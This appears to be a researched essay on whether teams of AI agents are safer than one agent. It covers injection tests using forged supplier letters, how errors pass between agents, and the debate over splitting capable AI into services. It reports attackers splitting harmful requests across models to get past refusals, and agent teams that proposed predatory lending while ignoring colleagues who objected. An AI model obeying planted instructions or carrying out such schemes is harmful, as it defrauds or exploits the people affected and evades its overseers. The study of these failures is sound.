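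But the scores depend on keyword rules. The rules count "you have" as a forbidden diagnosis, which would also match "if you have any questions". Yet on average the judge scored violations 0.08 points lower than three human experts did, so its scores are probably too high in some cases and too low in others. The same Llama model played interrogator, target and judge in the main runs, so the interrogator may have overlooked weaknesses it shared with the target.

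### What it means to find nothing

Suppose the company sends 200 forged letters containing hidden instructions through the copy of its system, and no account number changes. Let *p* be the chance that one such letter succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

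(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 200 letters the bound is 1.5 per cent. If the true rate were higher, more than 95 per cent of tests this size would produce at least one success.

Even a 1.5 per cent success rate would give a thief who sent 200 letters a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Lowering the upper bound to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 attempts without a success. If the judge misses a tenth of real successes, the bound for 200 letters rises to about 1.7 per cent.

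The attempts also have to be independent, and they aren't if the attacker learns from earlier ones. Wallace and colleagues found that, for the same number of tries, an attacker that could refine its earlier attempts succeeded more often than one that started afresh each time. When the attacker learns, the tester should count each complete search as one attempt. If ten searches all fail, the upper bound on the search success rate is 26 per cent (the 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for so few).

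More importantly, the bound covers only attacks of the kind tried. All 200 letters contained hidden instructions, so the test doesn't show whether the team would catch a forged letter that has no hidden instructions and just gives a new account number.

The same problem affects repairs. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which then failed on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the conversation itself. For indirect attacks, which arrive through documents and tools, Wallace and colleagues held back some of the strongest attacks and whole types of task from training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 and 89 per cent of those. The drop isn't a clean measure of over-fitting to one attacker, because the two sets differ in kind and difficulty, and grading errors lowered some of the scores. In a fresh run of the competition scenarios, fewer than 4 per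 cent of GPT-Red's attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded. The training clearly carried over to new attacks, though not completely.

Red-teaming works better with a variety of attackers. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, and a model hardened against those could remain vulnerable to others. Software fixes, such as removing a permission, depend less on the kind of attack used.

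One reproducible failure is enough to show that any of the first four premises is false for a particular system. Failed attacks support those premises much more weakly, and only for the attackers and budgets tested. Attack tests are most informative about the second premise, that the limits hold when someone misleads an agent, because a program can check whether the forbidden change happened. In the supplier example, if 200 forgeries did no harm, that would justify trusting the system somewhat more, but it would not be a good reason to drop the phone call.

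## How errors spread between agents, and the comparison with one agent

Attack tests do not settle the fifth premise, that dividing the work creates no more error or harm than it prevents. Error is easier to measure than harm, because researchers can compare the results of a team and a single agent on the same tasks. They can also deliberately damage a team and see whether it recovers.

### How a mistake travels

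Suppose one supplier's letter gives a new account number that is valid from 1 March. The planner summarises 300 letters and leaves out the date. The maker then follows the plan and writes a script that changes the number immediately. Every agent after the planner has followed its instructions. The planner had to guess which details the maker would need, whereas a single agent would probably still have had the letter in its context window.

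Losses like this are hard to notice. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, ran teams of agents more than 29,000 times, usually after tampering with a message between two of them. When a message never arrived, the team nearly always showed some sign of trouble at once. When a message had lost part of its evidence but still looked valid, 76.2 per cent of the failed runs gave no immediate warning. In one run, the verifying agent accepted a message that was missing three required pieces of evidence.

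Agents also tend to trust what earlier agents wrote. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline that gave a confident probability estimate even though its later stages never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* that a team could spot a bug in plain code but passed the same code when a comment claimed the bug had been fixed.

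Trust grows when several agents repeat the same mistake. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports an experiment that planted an error in the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents had adopted it after each message. In chains, the error advanced one agent at a time. It can spread faster where an agent hears it from several others. If each repetition has a chance *b* of persuading the agent, independently of the rest, then after *k* repetitions

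chance of adopting the error = 1 − (1 − *b*)ᵏ

With *b* at 30 per cent, three repetitions persuade the agent 66 per cent of the time.

The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that errors spread more among more capable models, because these models reach near-total consensus and correct almost nothing. The evidence is mixed. When Sheshanarayana and colleagues showed agents an invented group opinion, Gemini 3.5 Flash lost much less accuracy than a small Qwen model.

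Errors can also get through when an orchestrator merges results without checking them. If it gives ten helpers 30 letters each, and each helper has a 5 per cent chance of making a mistake in its batch, the combined list has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, chance of containing at least one mistake. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses this reasoning to show that a merged result from *n* independent agents fails at most *n* times as often as one agent's part. But one agent that worked through all ten batches at the same error rate would also fail about 40 per cent of the time, so unchecked merging doesn't add errors in this example, although the orchestrator misses a chance to catch them.

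### A five-step chain with and without checks

How often a multi-step job succeeds depends heavily on the handoffs and the checks. Suppose a job has five steps, each right 95 per cent of the time, and one wrong step spoils the result. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the job succeeds 0.95⁵, or about 77.4 per cent, of the time.

If a check added after each step catches 70 per cent of errors, and every caught error is repaired, the chance of an error surviving a step falls from 5 to 1.5 per cent. The job then comes out right 0.985⁵ = 92.7 per cent of the time.

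Real checks are less effective. With the figures used earlier for unsupervised rework, the check wrongly rejects 10 per cent of sound steps, and the maker repairs half of the real faults and breaks a quarter of the wrongly rejected steps. The chance of a bad step is then

0.05 − (0.05 × 0.7 × 0.5) + (0.95 × 0.1 × 0.25) = 5.6 per cent

That is worse than the 5 per cent without any check.

So far, one agent could be doing all five steps. If five agents do one each, the work passes through four handoffs. Suppose each handoff has a 2 per cent chance of losing a necessary detail without the checks detecting it. The chance of success is then multiplied by 0.98⁴, or about 0.92.

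| | One agent, % right | Five agents, % right |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 77.4 | 71.4 |
| Checks, with every caught error repaired | 92.7 | 85.5 |
| Checks, with unsupervised rework | 74.9 | 69.1 |

Error amplification is the team's error rate divided by the single agent's. One unchecked agent fails 22.6 per cent of the time and the five unchecked agents fail 28.6 per cent of the time, so the amplification is 28.6 ÷ 22.6 = 1.27. Adding good checks to the team lowers it to 0.64, which means the team removes more errors than it adds. The team would lose that advantage if each handoff dropped a detail more than about 4.4 per cent of the time.

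In each row of the table, the single agent does better than the team, because it can have the same checks without the handoffs. Adding a reviewer to one agent is a smaller change than dividing the work among five, and evidence that a reviewer helps doesn't show that dividing the work does.

A single check at the end would give a correct result 93.2 per cent of the time, about as often as five checks, if it also caught 70 per cent of wrong results and somebody could repair them. But it would come too late for a step that takes effect immediately, such as running the supplier script.

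### 260 comparisons with a single agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled comparison. Its latest version, from 2026, covers 260 configurations, each of which combines a model, a benchmark and a way of organising the agents. All configurations used the same prompts and tools and had about the same budget, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

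The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Independent agents work separately, and the system joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns work to three agents and examines what they return. Decentralised agents debate with one another, and a hybrid team has both an orchestrator and some direct discussion between agents.

The models were GPT-5 and two smaller versions of it, three Gemini models from 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. The results varied greatly by task.

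| Task | Single agent, % | Best team, change in score | Worst team, change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8 | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Software repair | 52.2 | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
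| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The changes are relative, so the best financial team scored 63.1 per cent, up from 34.9. Across all results, teams did 0.3 per cent worse on average than single agents.

The records of individual runs help explain the extremes. In the financial tasks, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at how a merger would affect operations. A single agent had to do these one after another and ran out of room. In one Minecraft task, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the ingredients and made the object. The centralised team used one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to do the only necessary work.

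Coordination also uses up the token budget. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Given the same 4,800 tokens, the single agent could use about 670 per turn and the hybrid team about 110. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the averages and predict 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. These predictions extrapolate from a few kinds of team, although the gains did level off or reverse in a separate test with up to nine agents.

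The single agent and the teams had equal token budgets but different step limits. According to the paper's appendix, a single agent could take at most 10 steps, while the three workers in a centralised team could take up to 45 between them. If this difference affected the comparison, it probably favoured the teams.

### The 45 per cent threshold and the fit

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula to predict the score of each configuration. According to the formula, adding agents tends to lower the score when a single agent already succeeds more than roughly 45 per cent of the time, because there are fewer failures left to fix and the coordination overhead remains.

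The statistical support for this finding is weaker than they suggest in calling it their most robust. The term that remains significant in their strictest test is the single agent's score, which mostly reflects that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for a team. The threshold comes from a different term, which measures how the effect of adding agents changes with that score. That term has a *p*-value of 0.004 in the ordinary analysis, but 0.105 once the analysis allows for there being only six benchmarks. The table also has exceptions on both sides of the threshold. A decentralised team improved on the single agent's 62.9 per cent in the office tasks, while most teams scored below the single agent's 34.4 per cent in the command-line tasks.

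The formula explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in scores among configurations left out of the fitting (cross-validated *R*² = 0.373). A much simpler formula, with only the model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents, reaches 0.360, so the measurements of messages, overhead and error amplification together add very little. An earlier version covered 180 configurations and had an *R*² of 0.513, the figure given in Kim and Liu's (2026) summary for Google Research, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*.

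The formula was better at ranking the ways of organising the agents, and correctly predicted the best one for 87 per cent of the held-out configurations. But when the researchers tried three newer models on the web research tasks, the formula wrongly predicted for each one that the hybrid team would do best.

| Newer model | Single agent, % | Best team, % | Independent agents, % |
|---|---|---|---|
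| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 48 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36 | 50 | 40 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34 | 48 | 36 |

Working in teams still clearly helped the two Gemini models. But Gemini 3 Flash solved 80 per cent of software repair tasks alone and between 60 and 80 per cent in teams, and working alone it beat every team on command-line tasks. Those two tests had only 20 tasks each, so differences of one or two tasks mean little. All of these models are now fairly old. A stronger model should exceed the 45 per cent mark on more tasks, but developers will also give it harder ones.

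### What 17.2 and 4.4 measure

The study's best-known result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. In their summary, Kim and Liu explained error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. The figures can't be right under that definition. A single agent in this study failed about 53 per cent of the time, so even a team that always failed would have an error rate only 1.9 times as high.

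The latest version of the paper separates two measures. The task-level measure is the one used in the five-step example:

task-level amplification = (share of tasks the team fails) ÷ (share of tasks the single agent fails)

Kim and colleagues put this at about 1.1 to 1.3. The paper's average success rates give 1.18 for independent agents and 0.98 to 1.03 for the other teams.

The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 come from the trace-level measure, which uses the tokens in the records of agents' runs to estimate how much extra computing work their coordination failures cause. Decentralised teams score 7.8 and hybrid teams 5.1. These numbers are hard to reconcile with others in the paper. Independent agents took only 58 per cent more turns than a single agent, and by the paper's count they had no coordination failures, because they never coordinated. It seems safest to rely only on the measure's ranking,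 in which independent agents come last. The measure also had no significant effect of its own on performance once the formula included the other measurements.

Agents forgot previously established facts in 24.1 per cent of cases when they worked independently and 8.3 per cent when they had an orchestrator, compared with 15.8 to 25.2 per cent for single agents. An orchestrator that compares results evidently catches some of these mistakes. Overall, teams whose agents checked one another made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors than single agents, and independent agents made 4.6 per cent more. The hybrid teams also had misread messages or conflicting assignments in 12.4 per cent of cases.

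A team can thus make fewer factual errors and still complete fewer tasks, if it spends its budget on talking.

### What goes wrong in failed runs

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of seven popular multi-agent frameworks into 14 types. The work covered 1,600 records of runs, with failure rates between 41 and 87 per cent depending on the framework, according to Meiklejohn (2026) in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*.

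| Group | Share of failures, % | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2 | Repeating steps (15.7), not knowing when to stop (12.4), disobeying the task (11.8) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3 | Acting against their own reasoning (13.2), drifting off the task (7.4), not asking for clarification (6.8) |
| Verification | 23.5 | Verifying wrongly (9.1), verifying incompletely or not at all (8.2), stopping too early (6.2) |

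Most of the 44.2 per cent comes from problems that a single agent can also have, such as repeating a step, rather than from badly defined roles. Disobeying an assigned role accounts for only 1.5 per cent. Weak or missing verification makes up 17.3 per cent, excluding runs that stopped too early. Withholding information from another agent and ignoring another agent's input together make up 2.7 per cent, though a rater can easily miss information that no agent sent.

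The shares cover only failures in teams, so they don't show how often a single agent would have failed at the same work. They suggest where a fix might help. According to Meiklejohn, adding a check of the result against the overall objective improved performance by 15.6 per cent.

Verification still matters with later models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same 14 types to agents carrying out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, an agent had wrongly approved a faulty result in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones. In all three models tested, this type showed the largest difference in frequency between failed and successful runs. The difference doesn't prove that wrong approvals caused the failures, because a verifier has more chances to miss an error in a run that contains more of them.

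Keeping agents' contexts separate changes which failures occur. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that each hold private information and answer to different people. It lists failures such as an agent never discovering that another has an ability it needs, or delegating a task and then not using the answer. It found no counterpart for three of Cemri's failure types, including repeated steps, because those types require agents that share one process. The supplier team falls between these cases because its agents have separate contexts but share one harness and one employer.

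### Breaking a team on purpose

Natural failures have many causes, so some researchers insert a known fault and measure the damage. Huang and colleagues made one agent in a team faulty, either by rewriting its instructions to produce hard-to-spot errors or by altering its messages before they reached the other agents. They tested six systems with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on programming, mathematics, translation and judging text.

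Teams arranged as a chain lost 23.7 per cent of their performance. Flat teams, in which all agents talk to each other, lost 10.5 per cent, and hierarchical teams lost 5.5 per cent. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend hierarchies. They attribute the smaller loss to a senior agent that sees several versions of the answer and can discard a bad one.

Zhou and colleagues got almost the opposite ranking in October 2026, using newer DeepSeek and Qwen models. They disrupted the messages rather than the agents, for example by deleting a message, delaying it or replacing it with an old one.

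| Structure | Performance lost with one faulty agent (Huang and colleagues), % | Tasks completed despite a damaged message (Zhou and colleagues), % |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 23.7 | 3.3 |
| Flat | 10.5 | 53.0 |
| Hierarchical | 5.5 | 3.2 |

The two groups use the same names for different structures. In the later experiment, the flat team was a chain with one extra connection, which carried the worker's evidence directly to the agent that made the final decision. The hierarchical team had one supervisor and one worker, so the supervisor had no second version to compare with the worker's. In both experiments, the structure that lost least gave the deciding agent another route to the information, which a team labelled "hierarchical" may not have.

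Much of the flat team's lead comes from the design. The extra connection carried a copy of the evidence from before the tampering, so an intact copy still arrived when the main message disappeared. Nearly all the gain came from faults at that point. When the worker never received its request, it had no evidence to send by either route, and the flat team did no better than the others. Zhou and colleagues also counted some runs with correct answers as failures because the supporting evidence was missing.

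Agents can also recover a lost result by looking for it again. In web administration tasks, some agents that had lost a result later received another copy. With one model, 74 of the 82 runs in which this happened succeeded, while all 28 runs without a later copy failed. This is consistent with *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which inserted 15 kinds of fault into three systems. Designs that loop back to earlier work neutralised over 40 per cent of the faults that made one-way pipelines collapse.

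Using a better model is not a reliable substitute for changing the structure. In the experiment with damaged messages, switching to the flat structure fixed 19.3 to 27.0 per cent of failed runs, while switching the model fixed at most 4.5 per cent. Jia and colleagues found that stronger models were more vulnerable to corrupted prompts because they followed the prompts more strictly. One of the inserted faults was an instruction to accept everything a particular agent wrote as true.

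The damage also depends on which agent is faulty. In two of the systems Huang and colleagues tested, errors in the agent that assigned the work did more damage than errors in the agent that carried it out. For the payment team, this makes the planner the most important agent to check, even though it has no password.

Checks recovered much of the loss. In one three-agent programming team, the success rate fell from 76.2 to 43.3 per cent when the coder's instructions were faulty. Telling every agent to challenge what it received, and adding an inspector that read and corrected all messages, raised the rate to 75.0 per cent. The paper's claim to recover 96.4 per cent of the loss comes from this team, which was the best case. The tests used short programs with planted faults, and an inspector that can rewrite every message would be dangerous if it were itself faulty.

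*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) had agents work out which of them had caused a failure. Each agent reviewed its own part in private and then voted, and the combined vote outperformed a single outside model in all nine comparisons. When the agents read one another's assessments before voting, they tended to converge on the same agent, often the wrong one. Letting them question each other took more computation and didn't fix the problem.

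### The case for one agent

The strongest argument for a single agent is that context gets lost when several agents divide the work. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued in a 2025 essay against building multi-agent systems because every action involves decisions that nobody writes down. In its example, two agents build parts of a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One draws a background that looks like Super Mario, the other draws a bird that doesn't match, and a third agent has to combine them. Both followed their instructions, but a single agent would have seen the background before drawing the bird.

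Comparisons with equal token use suggest that a single agent can match or beat a team on many tasks. A team that uses more tokens may win only because of the extra tokens, and a single agent given the same number might have won too. Kim and colleagues removed most of the difference in token use, and teams then did worse than single agents on planning and software repair. Bertalanič and Fortuna's debating teams did no better than agents that revised their answers alone, and Xu and colleagues found that one model playing every role in turn performed about as well as a team.

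Some tasks have more material than one agent can use well. Anthropic's 2025 account of its research system reports that an orchestrator with helpers beat a single agent by 90.2 per cent on the company's own research questions. The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and on a separate web-browsing test the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Critics can fairly attribute the improvement to the extra tokens. But a single agent can't always make good use of that many tokens, because its context window fills up. Dividing the reading among helpers lets the system use more tokens productively.

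Teams have an even better case when a program can check the result. Suppose each agent has a 1 per cent chance of finding a proof, and a proof checker such as Lean rejects every invalid one. If 300 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95 per cent

Here 299 agents can be wrong without spoiling the result, whereas one wrong agent was enough to spoil it in the example of the ten merged batches. The agents are equally independent in both cases, but this harness keeps only what passes a reliable test, while the other keeps everything. The proof checker also means that nobody has to trust one agent's summary of what another found. Somebody still has to check the statement in Lean, as with KAPPA, and few business tasks have a test this strict.

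For errors, the fifth premise holds when work splits into parts that need little discussion between agents, provided that something reliable checks the parts before they are combined. It often fails when each step depends on the last. The supplier job contains both kinds of work. Reading 300 letters is easy to divide, but scripting the change depends on the plan, and running it depends on the script. The company should therefore expect the extra handoffs to cause some mistakes that one agent would not have made. It may still accept them to keep the password away from the maker. It can reduce these mistakes by passing on the original letters along with the plan, and it can measure how the division affects errors by giving a single agent the same past jobs on a copy of the database.

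## Whether safe agents make a safe team

A team might carry out a harmful request that a single agent would refuse, because no member of the team saw enough of the job to object. Comparing the team's mistakes with a single agent's could still miss this harm, since the team may have carried out the request without making any mistake. The fifth premise covers harm as well as error, so it also needs evidence about such requests.

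### How a narrow role can hide a harm

Suppose the finance manager in the supplier example wants to punish 20 suppliers for complaining about the company to a regulator. He asks the agents to replace the suppliers' account numbers with closed ones so that their payments will fail for a few weeks. A single agent would read the reason along with the request and might refuse. In the team, the maker receives only a plan with 20 suppliers and 20 account numbers, and nothing in it looks wrong. The reviewer has the request, but its job is to find faults in the script, and the script does what the request asks, so the plan goes to the finance manager, who approves it himself.

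A harmless request can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the company has promised to notify every supplier before changing its account number. The planner divides the job into reading the letters, writing the script and running it, but assigns no agent to send the notices. The company then breaks its promise even though every agent does its part correctly.

Keeping the letters away from the maker protects it from planted instructions, but an agent that reads less is also less able to tell what its work is for. A developer who restricts information to limit damage therefore also limits which agents could recognise a harmful job.

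### Harmful tasks split among safe models

An attacker can exploit this. A fraudster might ask one model to write a polite notice about a change of bank, and another to copy the layout of a supplier's letter. Both are ordinary office tasks, and neither model receives the combined request, which it would refuse.

Jones and colleagues (2024) showed that an attacker can get harmful knowledge from a combination of safe models by splitting up the task. Srivastav and Zhang (2025) reported that breaking a harmful request into harmless-looking parts made attacks more successful. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) discuss both results and ask whether something similar happens when nobody is trying to get around the models' training.

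### The AI Organizations study

Shen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, gave 12 tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. Ten tasks were for a simulated consultancy and two were for a software team.

In each consultancy task, a client asked for a business proposal. Each task was based on a large enforcement action by a different US federal agency. In one, a bank wants to make its consumer lending 25 per cent more profitable. The bank mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and members of certain minorities, who refinance repeatedly and pay late fees. Countrywide Financial paid $335 million to settle a case about discriminatory lending.

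In the consultancy, agents acting as managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to imagine their discussion before writing its proposal.

Seven language models from different providers scored the proposals from 1 to 7 on two scales. The business scale came from consulting competitions and included focus on the client's problem, savings and speed. The ethics scale came from Claude's constitution, the published principles that Anthropic trains its models to follow, and covered areas such as discrimination, privacy and fair treatment. Shen and colleagues use "ethics" only to mean adherence to those principles.

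In the software team, a project manager divided the work among coding agents, and each coder needed another coder's approval. One task was to choose 50 news articles that would attract the most views while avoiding misinformation. The researchers had given false articles higher expected view counts, so the two aims conflicted. The other task was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. Here a program did the scoring, using views or cost for the business score and the share of misinformation or missed sepsis cases for the ethics score.

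With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. In the consultancy, the teams' ethics scores were 2.92 points lower on the seven-point scale. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals averaged 6.86 for ethics. When Shen and colleagues excluded all refusals, the gap fell to 2.27 points, so refusals account for only about 22 per cent of the original gap.

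In a shorter account of the study, Shen and colleagues report the results for the bank, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. In the example they give, the single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested services to improve customers' financial health. The team proposed finding customers in postal areas with household incomes below $45,000, selling them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles, and keeping records for "regulatory defense".

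The business scores partly reflect how the researchers defined success. Under their instructions, any proposal that replaced the client's problem with a more ethical one lost points, so a single agent that did this was bound to look less effective. The ethics gap doesn't depend on that rule, and it also appeared when paid annotators rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. The annotators judged what each proposal would do rather than how it was worded. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents 0.72 and teams 0.38, while the language models gave them 0.85 and 0.42. Only one annotator rated each proposal, and the annotators weren't chosen for expertise in ethics.

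The sepsis scores are harder to interpret. In runs with the later Opus 4.5, most single agents used a method that treated every patient by default. This misses no cases, so it earns a very high ethics score, but it goes far over the budget. A team that treated selectively would get a lower ethics score even if its policy were a reasonable compromise.

### How the objectors dropped out

Agents in the consultancy that considered the whole request raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, carried on. The agents that carried on ignored the objectors' emails, stopped writing to agents that refused, and passed their work to one another. The communication director therefore received material from willing agents and was less likely to refuse the request.

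Other agents noticed the problem but added cautious language to the proposal instead of rejecting it. In a version of the bank task whose prompts told agents to ignore ethics, one suggestion was a "Defensible Practice Score" for monitoring compliance paperwork. Shen and colleagues think that training models to be helpful contributes to this failure to reject proposals, because an agent may accommodate another agent's request as it would a user's. They based these explanations on reading the transcripts and did not test them experimentally, for instance by making agents answer every objection.

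How much a refusal achieves depends on what the harness does with it. Suppose each of five agents has a 60 per cent chance of refusing a harmful job, independently of the others. If the work continues as long as at least one agent is willing, the chance that it stops is

0.6⁵ = 8 per cent

If any refusal stops the work, the chance is

1 − 0.4⁵ = 99 per cent

A single agent would stop it 60 per cent of the time. The same five agents can therefore be much safer or much less safe than one, depending on this rule. Copies of one model would not refuse independently, so the real figures would be closer to 60 per cent in both cases. Letting any agent stop the work would also block more legitimate jobs. If each agent wrongly refuses 2 per cent of them, five agents would stop up to 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 per cent.

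The consultancy was close to the first arrangement. An agent could withdraw from the work but had no power to stop it.

### Constraints lost between agents

In the news task, the written request set a limit of 5 per cent misinformation. The single agent in one run used a formula that lowered an article's rank when the article looked false:

score = engagement × (1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk)

Misinformation still made up 20 per cent of its recommendations. In the corresponding team run, one agent wrote documentation that gave minimising misinformation as a goal, while another wrote this formula:

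priority = 0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

The software then recommended the articles with the highest priority, and 88 per cent of them were misinformation. They attracted 4.1 million views, compared with 2.7 million for the single agent's choices. The second formula would suit deciding which articles a fact-checker should read first, so the agent may have misunderstood what the ranking was for. If so, the harm came from an ordinary mistake at a handoff rather than a willingness to spread false news.

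In another run, the agent coding an evaluation script had no instructions about misinformation and chose a strategy that maximised it. It asked the agent responsible for the ranking engine to approve the strategy. That agent had written a more balanced method itself, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Approving agents tended to run the existing tests without checking whether the new code was consistent with their own.

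Shen and colleagues write in their introduction that simple review did not close the ethics gap in mitigation experiments, but they report no such experiment, and their conclusion leaves remedies such as monitoring agents to future work. The software results do show that a gap can exist in a team that already requires peer approval. They don't show how much the approvals helped, because there was no comparison team without approvals. The approvers also had no specific instruction to check the work against the original request.

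*Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a smaller simulation in which a team lost a fact instead of a constraint. Five agents ran finance, engineering, operations, customer service and compliance at a company whose customer had suffered an outage. The finance agent described the cause as "release timing" and left out a decision to hold an approval. The engineering agent worked from that description and dropped the decision entirely, and the operations agent then updated the work order. All five agents received decisive evidence in the fifth round, but none corrected the record. The billing system ended up showing the outage clock as stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough to entitle the customer to a credit and a review.

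A single agent in the same situation did not drift from the facts. But the experimenter had already tried several scenarios in which the team stayed accurate, so this example shows that the failure can happen but not how often. One of the changes that prevented the failure was a document that every agent could read, so a shared record of the request and the known facts might help, provided that no untrusted text gets into it.

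### Which teams have the problem

The gap depends heavily on the model. Shen and colleagues compared Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, with Opus 4.5, released that November. The table gives the effect of using a team instead of a single agent, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | +0.062 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
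| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | +0.013 | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News articles | +0.087 | No significant change | −0.142 | No significant change |

With Opus 4.5, the average ethics gap nearly disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks, and the teams lost most of their business advantage. Two consultancy scenarios, on a car plant and on influencing an election, still produced a few very unethical proposals. In the news task, single agents and teams both scored better on ethics than with the older model, but the gap remained. Shen and colleagues suspect that Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 extra training for work as an agent, since the company had tested it specifically for safety in such work. Both models are now old, and the study included nothing newer.

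Among the other three models, Shen and colleagues describe the gaps for Claude Sonnet 4 as similarly large, although its teams and single agents had similar business scores under ordinary prompts. They found no such gap with GPT-4.1, whose single agents also scored low on ethics, or with GPT-5-mini, whose agents often failed to send properly formatted emails. The absence of a gap can therefore mean that the single agent was no safer than the team, or that the team barely functioned.

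Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy with 3 to 16 agents, varying the hierarchy, the mix of roles and who could email whom. Reorganising the team made little difference to the ethics score, which depended mainly on how many agents had prompts telling them to ignore ethics. Even a few such agents lowered a team's ethics score without a proportional gain in business.

In the software tasks, going from one agent to several mattered more than how many agents were on the team. Single Opus 4.1 agents scored about 0.95 for ethics, while teams of two, four and eight scored roughly 0.75 to 0.85. With Opus 4.5, the ethics score fell as the number of agents rose from one to eight.

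There is only weak evidence that hiding the orchestrator from the other agents also makes a team less safe. In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, Fukui (2026) ran groups of five agents 365 times, with a visible leader, a hidden orchestrator or neither. Groups with a hidden orchestrator scored higher on a "dissociation" index, which combined the share of private writing with counts of certain keywords, but it is unclear what this index measures in a language model. When the groups reviewed a document with three planted errors, every group found at least one, whatever its structure.

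Much larger groups of agents may behave differently from these small teams. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns of "sudden turns", in which bad ideas or behaviour spread from agent to agent even though no agent has a lasting harmful goal. It cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found this risk currently easy to reduce.

### Soares's objection

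These experiments used ordinary models, but the idea of dividing AI work among separate systems was originally meant for far more capable ones. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that a collection of AI services could provide general abilities without relying on a single agent with its own goals.

In July 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of very capable AI, argued that such a division must fail in one of two ways. Either the services "fail to capture the heart of intelligence" and are too weak to matter, or one of them is intelligent enough to contain the whole problem of alignment, meaning the problem of making a capable system pursue what people want. His argument rests on four premises:

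1. The most important work requires general intelligence. Soares has in mind work that would end the period in which somebody could build a catastrophically dangerous system.
2. Services that each lack general intelligence can't supply it together.
3. A system with general intelligence will at some point become capable in many new areas at once, and its good behaviour won't extend to them. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn". Giving the system a narrow job doesn't prevent it.
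4. Other developers will build undivided systems, which will improve faster than people working with separate services can respond.

The first two premises imply that weak services are useless for this purpose, and the third implies that strong ones are dangerous. The fourth matters even if the services are useful, because their help may arrive too late. Soares presented this as a reply to an "imaginary Eric" and warned that he might be misrepresenting Drexler's actual views. He also complained that Drexler was avoiding the central problem instead of solving it. That is a fair description, but avoiding the problem is a good strategy if it works.

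When Soares's passage came up in a later online discussion, Drexler replied that he would limit a system's task and did not assume limited intelligence. A system can be extremely good at engineering design, planning or attack testing when each job has fixed time and resources, without needing a long-running project of its own. This challenges the idea that services must be either weak or dangerous. Drexler's answer to the fourth premise is to use such systems early to build strong defences, so that the useful resources would already be taken or protected before a dangerous system arrived.

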